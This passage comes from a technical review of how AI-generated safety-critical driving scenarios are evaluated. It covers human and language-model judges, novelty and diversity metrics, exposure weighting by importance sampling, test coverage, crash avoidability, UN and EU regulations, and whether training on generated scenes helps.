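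That conclusion rests on very little information. DeepScenario's collisions involved two kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and six types of collision, while the road surface depended on the weather and the road condition never changed. The 24 distinct collisions are therefore all the possible combinations (2 × 2 × 6). The distance test shows little more than that rain, clear weather, day, night and the six collision types all occur in California. None of the five attributes describes speeds, gaps or manoeuvres, so neither measure could detect a car that moved unrealistically.

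### Human ratings

People can judge whether a manoeuvre is realistic, and they usually find generated ones very realistic. Thirty licensed drivers gave the scenarios in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* an average of 4.77 out of 5 for plausibility and 4.93 for danger. In *TrafficAlign* (2026), six graduate students rated how likely 100 generated scenarios were to occur in their intended location. The averages were 4.55 for New York City and 4.63 for Yellowstone.

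Such scores are hard to interpret without a comparison, and neither study reports ratings of real crashes or deliberately faulty scenarios alongside the generated ones. If the drivers would also have given 4.7 to a scenario with impossible timing, their score of 4.77 is not evidence that the generated scenarios are realistic. The *TrafficAlign* study could have tested its raters by mislabelling some Yellowstone scenarios as New York.

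*WMEval* (2026), a test of software that generates interactive video, had a better design. Three people scored 126 videos without knowing their source. Some were reference scenes made with a conventional game engine. The references averaged 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the four generators scored between 0.51 and 0.84. The raters judged whether a scene fitted its prompt, not how anyone drove, but their scores show they could tell good examples from bad ones.

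### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow, so researchers have tried language models instead. An early test, *Reality Bites* (2024), took 64 scenarios from DeepScenario and made small changes to produce eight variants of each, 512 in all. It then measured how consistently GPT-3.5, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B judged them to be realistic. GPT-3.5 was the most robust and Mistral-7B the least.

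*A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) turns this method into a tool called DriveRLR and repeats the experiment with newer models. DriveRLR slightly changes one value for another vehicle, for instance by multiplying its position by 1.01. It then describes the scenario in words and prompts the model several times to judge whether it is realistic. The robustness score ranges from −5 to 20 and is higher when the model consistently and confidently rates the scenario and its variants as realistic.

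| | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 61% | 80% | 74% |
| Robustness, overall | 10.7 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Robustness, lowest and highest of four roads | 7.2 and 16.9 | 11.8 and 13.6 | 9.1 and 17.1 |
| Robustness, lowest and highest of four weather and light conditions | 8.7 and 13.4 | 11.7 and 12.8 | 11.9 and 13.7 |

The road affected the results more than the choice of model did. GPT-5 scored 16.9 on one road and 7.2 on another, a difference more than four times the gap between the best and worst models overall.

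The main weakness of both studies is that they treat every scenario as realistic. The success rate is therefore the share of scenarios that a model accepts, and a program that always answered "realistic" would score 100%. The studies never measured how often a model accepts an impossible scenario, which is the more important error when filtering generated scenarios. GPT-5 scored lowest, but it may simply have been the strictest of the three.

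Some of its rejections may have been correct. DeepScenario's scenarios came from a simulator, with constraints meant to keep them realistic, but nobody observed these events on a road. The variants are even less certain to be realistic. If positions are measured from the map's origin, a car 300 m away moves 3 m when the tool adds 1%, which is nearly the width of a lane and could put the car partly in oncoming traffic.

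*Non-penetrating World Models* (2026) later measured both kinds of error. It used four models to check generated videos for physical violations, such as something passing through a solid object. Three people who were not among the authors labelled a random sample, and a majority agreed on 269 videos, 44 of which contained a violation.

| Judge | Share of violations it caught | Share of its alarms that were correct |
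|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 59% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 71% |

The two closed models come reasonably close to human judgement on this task, while the two open ones miss more than 40% of the violations. There were only 44 violations, so the gap between Claude and GPT-6 in the share they caught could be due to chance. Overall accuracy would have been a poor measure, because a judge that approved every video would have been right 84% of the time. The study leaves open whether the same models can recognise implausible driving, which often depends on timing and intention.

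Model judges can also score too high while still ranking systems correctly. In *WMEval*, the judge's ranking of the four generators and the reference nearly matched the human ranking. But its scores were generally higher than people's, with one generator getting 0.78 from the judge and 0.52 from people, so *WMEval* used them only to compare systems. A plausibility score of 0.95 from an uncalibrated judge is similarly hard to interpret.

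### When language models both write and grade

Huang and colleagues had a language model check Any2Critical's finished scenarios against rules, and the scenarios received a plausibility score of 0.95. But they had already passed much the same rule check during generation (section 5), so a high score was almost guaranteed.

The team's experiments suggest that the score isn't very sensitive. It fell only to 0.88 without the rules, about the same as without the crash database (0.87). The generator may behave sensibly even without rules, or the judge may be lenient, but the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

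Even when several model judges agree, their judgments still need to be checked against people's. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), Gemini, GPT and Claude read another model's comments on edited images, such as a remark that the fog looked like a filter, and decided whether each comment described a failure of realism. All three agreed in 97.4% of cases. They may all have been right, but models trained on similar text may also share the same blind spots.

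The problem becomes worse when a generator is trained on the judge's scores. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), a system that generates driving video, uses a vision-language model's rating of physical plausibility as one of its training rewards. Wu and colleagues suggest using DriveRLR's score similarly, to steer a generator towards more realistic scenarios. A generator can raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes or by becoming more realistic, and a high score from the same judge cannot show which happened. The *WAM-Sim0.1* team therefore did well to have 15 experts compare its videos with those of four other systems in 60 driving scenes.

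Huang and colleagues also have a reply to the circularity objection. In a double-blind evaluation, drivers and engineers rated 98% of Any2Critical's scenarios as highly plausible. This is better evidence than the 0.95, because people don't share a language model's particular biases. But the details of the evaluation are in an appendix, and the main text mentions no real crashes or rule-free scenarios for comparison. Very lenient raters would also have approved nearly all the scenarios.

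People may also overlook the unnatural foresight that Any2Critical's repair loop can give the other car (section 5), because in a single clip the car's timing may look like bad luck. Raters would be more likely to notice it if they watched twenty clips and saw the other car arrive at exactly the wrong moment every time.

One way to avoid the circularity is to test the grader on cases with known answers. *Non-penetrating World Models* did this with a separate program that measures the positions of objects and doesn't rely on a language model. The program was right on 366 of 391 rendered videos. It recognised 149 of 152 cases in which something moved through an obstacle, and misjudged 20 of 219 in which an object correctly collided and slid.

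Blind expert scoring is another option. In *An interactive enhanced driving dataset for autonomous driving* (2026), three researchers scored 100 answers to "what if" questions about traffic without seeing the scores from the model judge, GLM-4.7. The paper concludes that GLM-4.7 was a reliable stand-in for experts. That check covered written answers, so anyone who wants a model to judge whole scenarios would need to repeat it with scenarios.

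### Is it new?

A generator could pass all the checks so far by copying its seed records, so novelty needs a separate check. Novelty depends on which known scenarios are used for comparison, just as some definitions of a corner case depend on the dataset (section 2). Most novelty measures use the same embeddings and cosine similarity as AutoScenario's matching test, but here lower similarity is better.

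Aasi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Out-Of-Distribution Scenarios Using Language Models*, proposed an early measure of unusualness. Their system has GPT-4o build a tree of unusual events, in which every path from root to tip is one scenario, and then removes the branches that CARLA has no objects for. To measure how unusual a scenario g is, they compare its description with descriptions b₁, b₂ and so on of ordinary city driving:

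unusualness(g) = the lowest value of cos(g, bᵢ) over all i

Hubert and colleagues use the highest value instead and call it originality:

originality(g) = the highest value of cos(g, bᵢ) over all i

The name is confusing, because a lower score means a more original scenario. The difference between the two formulas is easiest to see with invented numbers for a set of three real scenes:

| Generated scenario | Similarity to the three scenes | Unusualness | Originality |
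|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the first scene | 1.00, 0.85, 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| A deer on the road | 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The originality score identifies the copy. The unusualness score compares each scenario with the real scene it resembles least, so the copy appears further from ordinary driving than the deer scenario. Aasi and colleagues also state that a higher value means a more unusual scenario, but their formula calculates similarity. Taken literally, the formula would give higher scores to scenarios that resemble ordinary traffic.

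Diversity scores compare the generated scenarios with one another. Aasi and colleagues measure each scenario's similarity to its closest neighbour in the set and average the results, so duplicates raise the score. Hubert and colleagues consider this too harsh on large sets, because almost every scenario in them will have a close neighbour. They compare each scenario with the least similar one instead.

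Their version depends on a single neighbour, the same flaw they had found in the unusualness score. Suppose a set contains 99 copies of one scenario and a single different one, with a similarity of 0.75 between the two. The different scenario is the least similar to each copy, so the set scores 0.75 and appears diverse. The 2024 version would score it at almost 1. An average over all pairs, which the team uses for some of its other comparisons, would be about 0.995.

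A more useful idea from the same paper is to divide each description into five layers: the road, the structures around it, temporary changes, moving objects, and weather and light. Gemini 2.5 Pro described ten real scenes from nuScenes in this form, then changed one layer at a time to create 500 new scenarios, including one with a truck and a mattress added to the road. When Hubert and colleagues compared whole descriptions, the originality score was 0.97 or 0.98, because four of the five layers had stayed the same. When they compared only the edited layers, the score fell to 0.83–0.91. A score for the whole scene can therefore understate how much the edited layer changed.

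The team also counted objects by type, which avoids the quirks of embeddings. By this measure, the moving objects in the generated scenes were much more varied than those in the real ones, with an average similarity of 0.63 instead of 0.91. But some of this apparent variety came from missing traffic, as the number of moving objects per scene fell from 6.4 to 2.7. When the model added something strange, it tended to leave out the ordinary cars or combine them into one entry, such as "a mix of sedans and SUVs".

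Novelty can also conflict with matching the source photo. Lu and colleagues created ten scenarios from each photo and present the spread in road layouts as evidence of diversity. In their general scenes, the number of lanes averaged 6.0 with a standard deviation of 3.3. Part of that spread comes from differences between the photos, but if the ten scenarios from one photo have different road layouts, some of those layouts must be wrong. These scores also don't penalise implausibility, so an absurd scenario could rate as highly original. Novelty is therefore worth measuring only for scenarios that have already passed a plausibility check.

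Counting types is a simpler alternative. *LeGEND* (2024), a generator that starts from accident reports, counts how many distinct types of critical scenario it finds and how many simulations it needs to find them all. Ninety-nine copies of a scenario then count as one type, although the total depends on how finely someone divides the types. By this kind of count, DeepScenario contains six combinations of weather, lighting and collision type that are missing from the 282 California reports. Five involve rain and three involve pedestrians. They are new relative to those reports, but a car hitting a pedestrian on a rainy night is a familiar kind of accident.

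## How often generated events would happen, and what a test set covers

A generated event can be plausible and new and still be so rare that hardly any car will ever meet it. A collision rate doesn't reveal this, because whoever builds the test set decides how many scenarios of each kind go into it. Risk on the road also depends on exposure, meaning how often each situation occurs per mile or hour of real driving:

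failures per mile = Σ eᵢ · fᵢ

Here eᵢ is the exposure, or how often situation i occurs per mile, and fᵢ is the probability that the system fails in that situation. Simulation can estimate fᵢ, but eᵢ has to come from real traffic data.

Two invented events illustrate how misleading a test set can be:

| Event | Exposure | Chance that the system fails | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
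| A | Once in 100,000 miles | 50% | 5 |
| B | Once in 100 million miles | 100% | 0.01 |

A test set with 100 runs of each event would produce 150 failures in 200 runs, a rate of 75%. On the road, the system would fail about 5 times per million miles, and 99.8% of those failures would come from A. Fixing B would cut the test failure rate from 75% to 25% but hardly change the road rate. Fixing A would cut the road rate by a factor of 500, but the test set would still show 50% failures. B would matter as much as A only if each of its failures did 500 times as much harm as one of A's.

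Any2Critical's collision rates (section 5) have the same limitation, so nobody can convert a rate of 77% or 100% into crashes per mile.

### Weighting each failure

Testers can correct for an unnatural mix if they know two probabilities for each scenario x: p(x), its probability in real traffic, and q(x), the probability that the generator produces it. The method is called importance sampling and rests on a simple identity:

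Σ p(x) · f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

The left side is the failure probability in real traffic. The right side is an average over generated scenarios, with each failure multiplied by the weight p/q. After N generated runs, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ [p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)] · Iₙ

where Iₙ is 1 if run n failed and 0 if it did not.

In the example, A accounts for 1,000 of every 1,001 encounters with the two events, but the test set contains equal numbers of both. Each failure in A therefore has a weight of about 2, and each failure in B has a weight of about 0.002. The 50 failures in A add up to 99.9 and the 100 failures in B to 0.2, so the weighted failure rate over 200 runs is 50.05%. Multiplying this rate by the 10.01 encounters per million miles gives the correct road rate of 5.01 failures per million miles.

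Simple random sampling needs about 1/(P · ε²) simulation runs to estimate a failure probability P with a relative error of ε. If P is one in 100,000 and the error should be 10%, that is 10 million runs. Using a generator that produces failures more often can greatly reduce this number, but the generator must be able to produce every kind of failure that can occur in real traffic. Weighting cannot correct for a scenario that is never generated, such as a flooded road. The weights must also stay moderate, or a single failure with a huge weight can dominate the estimate.

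### Generators with known probabilities

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, built an early system of this kind for six cars on about 2 km of a Californian motorway. They trained models of human drivers on traffic recorded there and defined p by assigning probabilities to starting positions, speeds and driving styles. To obtain q, their software repeatedly ran batches of simulations, picked out the most dangerous runs and shifted the probabilities towards them. Under the final q, other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and the cars behind it were 20% faster.

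For one of the two drivers O'Kelly and colleagues tested, the rarest event was a time-to-collision of at most 0.14 seconds. Ordinary sampling produced it twice in 100,000 runs, so the standard error was 71% of the estimate. Sampling from q reduced the error to 45% with the same number of runs. But finding q had taken another 500,000 runs, and using those for ordinary sampling would have reduced the error further. The method is more attractive when q takes few runs to find or engineers can reuse it. For the second driver, which used camera images, they planned 20,000 runs for the search and obtained up to 18 times as many dangerous events as with ordinary sampling.

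*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports much larger savings. In their method, the surrounding traffic behaves naturally most of the time. A neural network determines when one vehicle makes a dangerous move and with what probability, so the software can calculate each run's weight. The network learns only from critical moments, because uneventful ones contain almost no information about crashes.

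On a 400 m stretch of two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 adversarial runs, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million runs in natural traffic. The unweighted adversarial rate was about 20,000 times too high. After weighting, the two estimates agreed, and the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% fell from 190 million to 91,000. This reduction, a factor of about 2,100, is smaller than 20,000 presumably because the weights vary so much from crash to crash.

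The agreement is less precise than it appears. The 234 million runs in natural traffic must have contained only about 37 crashes, so a bias of 20% could have gone unnoticed. A generator that gets better at causing crashes also does not necessarily get better at measuring risk. Feng and colleagues report a version of the training that produced more and more crashes yet underestimated the true rate.

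The estimate also depends on how well p describes real traffic. Researchers can check this by running a traffic model without an automated vehicle and comparing its crashes with police records. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, the simulated crash rate at one roundabout was 1.25 per 10,000 km and the real rate was 1.21. The types and severity of the crashes also matched, which is stronger evidence than the overall rate because a modeller can adjust a simulation to match a single number.

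Waymo researchers Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues (2024) took p directly from driving logs instead of modelling traffic. In *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, they gave each of 44,911 recorded segments the same probability and counted the 1% with the lowest simulated time-to-collision as near accidents. They fitted a statistical model to a small number of simulations, which took as much computation as 50 full ones, to predict which other segments were likely to be dangerous. They then drew about 2,250 segments for full simulation, favouring these, and weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

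This sample contained 51% of the near accidents, compared with 5% for random sampling, and the standard error of the estimated rate was about 9% instead of 37%. The 37% baseline seems too high, since a simple random sample of that size should have an error of about 21%, but the improvement is still substantial. The method can find only dangers that resemble something in the logs, so it gives zero probability to any hazard the fleet has never encountered.

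*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied related methods to a commercial self-driving truck. In a simulated motorway cut-in, software added errors to the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. The methods found failures where plain random sampling found none. Estimating the rate of these failures on real roads would require data on how often the truck's sensors make such errors and how often vehicles cut in that way.

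### Why q is unknown for a language model

Engineers designed the generators above so that q can be calculated. A language model also assigns a probability to every text it writes, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses these probabilities to estimate how often a model produces a specified failure. The method samples texts from a modified model that fails more often, then weights each text by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one.

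That doesn't work for driving scenarios, because many different texts can describe the same cut-in. The cut-in's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all those texts, and nobody can list them all. Retrieval, repair loops and plausibility filters then change which scenarios survive. Knowing q would still not be enough, because p has to describe traffic, while a language model's probabilities come from text, and people write far more about crashes than about uneventful commutes.

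Testers could estimate q roughly by generating 10,000 scenarios, sorting them into templates and counting. They could then take p for each template from driving data. This would correct the mix of templates but not the mix of scenarios within each one. If real cut-ins mostly leave a gap of 40 m and the generated ones leave 10 m, the estimated failure probability for cut-ins will be too high whatever weight the template gets. Finer templates would reduce the problem but leave fewer examples in each.

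Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How corner is a corner case?*, address part of this difficulty. They point out that a language prompt doesn't specify how extreme a scenario should be compared with what would normally happen next. Their own generator, a diffusion model trained on highD, accepts a percentile instead. From about one second of recorded traffic, a neural network estimates the distribution of the smallest post-encroachment time between the ego vehicle and its neighbours over the next seven seconds. The generator then aims for

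target = F⁻¹(1 − r)

where F is the cumulative form of that distribution and r is the requested percentile. A request of 0.9 asks for a gap so short that only a tenth of natural continuations would be tighter. That might be one second in dense traffic and three in sparse traffic.

The generator came within 0.05 of the requested percentile in 1,422 of 1,440 cases. That tolerance is too wide for rare events, because a request for the 99th percentile (one case in 100) would count as met at the 94th (one in 17). Most requests missed by much less, with an average error of 0.007, but even that is too large for crashes, which are closer to one in a million. Data as uneventful as highD can hardly support an estimate for events that rare. The percentile also describes only what follows a given second of traffic, so testers would still need to know how often that kind of second occurs.

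Liu and colleagues also describe a 2026 system that combines a language model with a method of this type. The language model guides a diffusion model that generates car-following and cut-in scenarios at a chosen level of risk. Each level is a fixed range of time-to-collision or post-encroachment time, so the user controls how dangerous a scenario is but not how often it would occur.

### What crash records leave out

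A crash count alone doesn't measure exposure, because it also depends on the drivers' chance of failing. Suppose people had 100 crashes of one type in a billion miles. They might have met the situation 100,000 times and almost always avoided a crash, or met it 200 times and crashed in half of them. An automated system that fails 10% of the time would crash 10,000 times over the same distance in the first case and 20 times in the second. Records of near misses and uneventful encounters would distinguish the two cases, but crash databases don't include them.

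The records are also less complete for conventional vehicles than for automated ones. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an older estimate of one crash per 42,017 miles for automated vehicles and one per 500,000 miles for conventional ones. Part of that gap probably arises because companies must report minor crashes, which private drivers often settle without telling the police. In the paper's own sample of Californian crashes, 75.5% caused only slight damage.

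Researchers' filters distort the data further. Li and colleagues started with 615 reports and kept the 322 in which the vehicle was driving itself and two parties were involved. About 62% of these happened at or near intersections, compared with 91% of the 235 crashes that Parashar and Fan kept from NHTSA's records (section 5). The databases differ, but Parashar and Fan's filter must explain some of the gap, because it kept only vehicles that were going straight or turning. They had already dropped 384 records with redacted descriptions, and companies may redact some types of crash more often than others.

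Reporting rules also change. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew its reporting requirement for automated vehicles in a streamlined form, with more focus on safety-critical information. After such a change, the number of reports may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to safety.

Exposure therefore has to be estimated from records that include successful driving. Waymo's figure of 0.03% (section 3) is a start, but it combines all unusual events into one number.

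In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a large US study that recorded everyday driving at six sites. Their software selected 118 test cases from 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes, and weighted them so that together they resemble the whole collection. They then estimated crash rates for two hypothetical systems that each fail five cases. The estimate is a tiny fraction of the human crash rate for the system whose failed cases have very low weights, and 13.9 times the human rate for the system whose failed cases have higher weights.

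The example clearly shows why weights are needed, but the second figure is doubtful. Three of the five failed cases have weights above 0.02. If a weight represents a share of driving, a system that always failed one of these cases would crash in about one of every fifty 15-second segments, or about every 12 minutes. Yet a rate 13.9 times the human one means a crash about every 26,000 miles. The formula scales down all failures to correct for the large number of crashes in the collection, which seems right for failures in the crash cases but not for failures in ordinary driving.

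The team also excluded single-vehicle crashes. Such a collection would not include a car driving into floodwater or a row of cones, and weighting the cases would not correct that omission.

### What a test set covers

Even with perfect weights, testers need to know which situations the test set lacks. The usual word for this is coverage, but it has no agreed definition. For example, a catalogue with 12 road types, 20 combinations of manoeuvres, 6 kinds of weather and light, and 5 regions would have 7,200 possible combinations. A set of 240 well-chosen scenarios could include every value and even every pair of values, such as each road type in each region, but only about 3% of the full combinations. Its makers could truthfully report coverage of 100% or 3%, depending on whether they counted pairs or full combinations.

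Counting combinations also doesn't measure how often each one occurs or how difficult it is. A few hundred of the 7,200 might account for nearly all driving, while others, such as snow in a region that never has any, may not exist. A cut-in with a 60 m gap would count the same as one with a 5 m gap. If the catalogue has no category for floods, a test set can reach 100% coverage without including one. O'Kelly and colleagues doubted any claim of coverage because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

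Qian and colleagues define coverage by distance instead. Their software describes each case with 48 numbers, such as the lowest speed and the variation in sideways acceleration, and is designed to choose cases that are widely spread. They measure representativeness separately, by how closely the weighted cases match ordinary driving. The two goals can conflict. An older method spread its cases even more widely by most measures, but 117 of its 118 cases came from the most unusual 5% of the collection. Qian and colleagues' selection included all six cases beyond the 99.99th percentile and still matched ordinary driving well. But the 48 numbers describe only the vehicle's motion and its nearest neighbour, so a wide spread is little evidence that the cases cover different weather, road signs or unusual objects.

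Parashar and Fan's method of writing one scenario per cluster (section 5) draws only on situations in which a car has already crashed and that the simulator can reproduce, although they argue that it ensures coverage.

A test set can cover many situations but few distinct failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a model trained to produce collisions with cars arriving from any of the four arms of an intersection. Collisions with cars from the north were much more frequent and soon dominated the training data, which led the model to miss the others. The researchers solved this by training a separate model for each arm. A language model that keeps revising scenarios until one ends in a crash could similarly produce mostly the easiest failures, so testers should count distinct failures as well as scenarios.

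### Could a good driver have avoided the crash?

Some generated crashes are unavoidable, and a system that has one has not necessarily done anything wrong. Testers therefore often ask whether a competent driver could have prevented the crash. A simple version of the test uses the stopping distance:

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 13 m/s, about 29 mph. A driver who reacts after one second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so braking alone cannot prevent the collision. At 8 m/s, the same driver needs less than 13 m and stops in time.

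Whether the crash is avoidable depends on where the test begins. If the scenario starts when the pedestrian appears, the crash is unavoidable at 13 m/s, but a careful driver given ten more seconds might have slowed down beside the parked vans. Many generated scenarios last only a few seconds and begin with the ego vehicle at a set speed, which can make a preventable crash look unavoidable.

Unavoidable crashes can still be useful tests. The driver in the example, initially travelling at 13 m/s, hits the pedestrian at about 12 m/s. A system that reacts after 0.3 seconds would hit them at less than 4 m/s. Both outcomes count equally in a collision rate, but the second is far less likely to be fatal. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, notes that a planned United Nations catalogue of test scenarios should not be limited to avoidable and reasonably foreseeable ones.

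Testers can run a model of a careful driver through each generated scenario. If the model avoids the crash and the tested system does not, the scenario probably reveals a fault in the system. One run may not be enough, because an attacker on a fixed path can miss a car just because the car is a few metres from where the generator expected it. If testers remove unavoidable crashes from a system's estimated crash rate but not from the human rate, the comparison will favour the system.

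Fault is harder to define than avoidability. O'Kelly and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. They preferred to measure danger without assigning blame, with p reflecting how unlikely such a truck is.

### What standards and regulations require

The 2022 standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when all the equipment works as designed. It sorts scenarios into known and unknown, and into hazardous and harmless. Developers have to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and provide evidence that few unknown hazardous ones remain. A language model can help with the second task by suggesting hazards nobody has listed, but a long list of suggestions doesn't show how many are still missing.

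ISO 34502 describes a process for scenario-based safety evaluation. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard offers guidance only for limited-access highways, so it doesn't cover the city junctions where many of the crashes above happened. It also leaves out misuse and cybersecurity.

The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles sets parameters for the relevant traffic scenarios. It also requires manufacturers to document that their system is free of unreasonable risk in those scenarios throughout the system's life.

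In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules consist of a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, which is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. Regulation No. 185 was still pending in early December. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notification. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) had asked in January for public comments on the global technical regulation to help decide the government's position.

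Both texts rely on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that the global text doesn't set a single pass mark. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the text's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The legal standard therefore depends partly on whether such a driver could have avoided a crash, although regulators and manufacturers still have to agree on how that driver would behave in each scenario.

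According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers will have to combine simulation with track and road tests, run a safety management system and monitor their vehicles after launch. Monitoring is especially useful for estimating exposure, because it can correct a wrong estimate of how often a hazard occurs.

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* describes Regulation No. 185 as the first to require proof that tests cover the conditions a system is designed for. By its account, manufacturers need a documented method with metrics and targets, and a mileage total is not enough. Foretellix sells software for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in a strict reading. If its reading is correct, each manufacturer will have to choose and defend its own definition of coverage, and coverage percentages from different companies may not be comparable.

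A proposed amendment from June, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. For a language-model generator, those limitations would include the unknown q. A manufacturer could still use the generator to look for faults, but would need driving data to argue that the faults it found or missed matter on the road.

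## Whether training on generated events helps

Developers can use generated events for training as well as testing, and the trained systems nearly always do better in the tests the developers report. These results are weak evidence that the training helps if the test events came from the same generator, because the system may have learned patterns peculiar to that generator and little about danger. Tests on real recordings that the generator never used provide better evidence.

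Zhang and colleagues published an early result in 2024 for ChatScene, which assembles dangerous scenes from a library of Scenic code (section 5). Their neural-network driver crashed in 55.9% of test scenes before further training, 4.3% after further training on ChatScene's scenes, and 13.5% after further training on scenes from the best of four older generators. The "9% reduction in collision rates" in the paper's abstract is the difference between 13.5% and 4.3%, so it compares ChatScene with the best older generator rather than with no extra training.

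The test scenes took place on two routes that the driver had not trained on, but in the same simulator and with the same eight types of hazard. About a fifth of them came from ChatScene itself. If the driver trained on the rival's scenes crashed 46 percentage points more often in that fifth than the driver trained on ChatScene's, that difference could account for ChatScene's whole lead. The main results are averages over all five generators, so they cannot rule this out. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate driver for each type of hazard, tested each one ten times during training and reported its best score.

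One of ChatScene's published programs shows why it matters when training and test scenarios share an origin. The car ahead drives normally until the ego vehicle comes within a set distance of at most 20 m, and then brakes. A driver that learns to stay 21 m behind will never trigger the braking in training or in a test built from the same program, but on a real road the car ahead may brake at any distance.

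### Choosing practice from past failures

Zhang and colleagues fixed their training scenes in advance, and such scenes can become too easy as a driver improves. *CurricuVLM* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) generated new scenes during training, based on the learner's latest crashes. The learner used TD3, one of the training algorithms in section 5, and practised in MetaDrive on 400 recorded Waymo scenarios.

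After each crash, GPT-4o describes what happened from a few key frames. Once it has described 20 events, it looks for a pattern and recommends what to practise, such as reacting earlier to merging cars. However, the generator uses only the direction of the danger (front, behind, left or right) from this advice.

DenseTNT, a model trained on recorded traffic, then proposes several paths for each nearby vehicle and gives each path a probability. Software picks the path with the highest score:

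score = p(path) · Σ p(response) · λᵗ

The sum covers the learner's recent responses that would end in a collision from the chosen direction. p(response) is the probability that the current learner would respond that way, t is the time of the collision, and λ is a number below 1, so later collisions count less. A path scores highly if a real driver might take it and the learner would probably fail to avoid it. The share of generated scenes rises during training up to a fixed limit.

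To check the diagnosis, Sheng and colleagues blocked the learner's simulated lidar in one direction at a time. The generated vehicles then clustered in the blind area. The loop can therefore find a known weakness, at least when there are only four possibilities.

The learner was tested on 100 recorded scenarios that it had not trained on, and on dangerous versions of them made by the paper's own generator. CAT and CLIC also adapt the training scenarios to the learner but use no language model. TD3-PID adds a safety constraint to the basic algorithm.

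| Driver | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, generated tests | Route completed, recorded traffic | Average speed, recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 18.9% | 39.7% | 73% | 8.1 m/s |
| CAT | 15.5% | 32.1% | 73% | 8.5 m/s |
| CLIC | 15.1% | 26.2% | 68% | 9.3 m/s |
| CurricuVLM | 16.0% | 25.1% | 76% | 9.5 m/s |
| TD3-PID | 22.8% | 29.4% | 6% | 4.2 m/s |

CurricuVLM cut TD3's crash rate by 14.6 points on the generated tests but by only 2.9 points in recorded traffic, where CAT and CLIC did slightly better. The generated tests give CurricuVLM an advantage because the same generator made its training scenes. Even on those tests, its lead over CLIC is only 1.1 points, about as much as results varied between training runs.

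The crash rate on the generated tests rose to 32.6% without the language model's analysis and was 31.5% with a fixed set of dangerous scenes. Practice that targets the learner's weaknesses therefore seems to help, but CLIC's result suggests that choosing such practice doesn't require a language model. The recorded traffic is a more independent test, but it replays drives without added hazards, so it provides little evidence about rare events.

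### Camera footage from text and real clips

A system that drives by camera has to train on images, so some generators now produce camera footage. Many are world models, neural networks that predict what a car's sensors will record next, given what the car does. One use of generated footage is to show a driving system situations slightly different from those in its logs. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) moved the ego vehicle off its recorded path, generated a suitable response and rendered the matching camera views. They report that mixing the generated data with real data made three types of planner more robust.

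In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used generated footage to fix a fault in their detector, which locates road users around the car. It almost never recognised trucks carrying large trees, whose branches hide nearly the whole truck from behind. The team had fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

M4World started as a general text-to-video model, which the team retrained on about 40,000 ten-second driving clips. Its inputs include a map, the ego vehicle's path and a short text about the weather and time of day. For each nearby object, it also takes a three-dimensional box, a category, a picture and a written description. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, wrote the descriptions for the training clips. Language helps control what things look like, and the boxes determine where they are. People, rather than a language model, identified the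 tree-hauling truck as a problem.

The base model did not draw such rare objects reliably, so Cheng and colleagues tuned a small set of extra weights on the few real clips. Half of the tuning examples showed the truck and half showed ordinary driving, so that the model could still draw other traffic. They then generated 500 ten-second clips with the truck in them and added them to 50,000 real clips to train the detector.

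| Training data | Tree-hauling trucks found | Average precision on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7% |
| The same, plus 500 synthetic clips | 69.7% | 66.8% |

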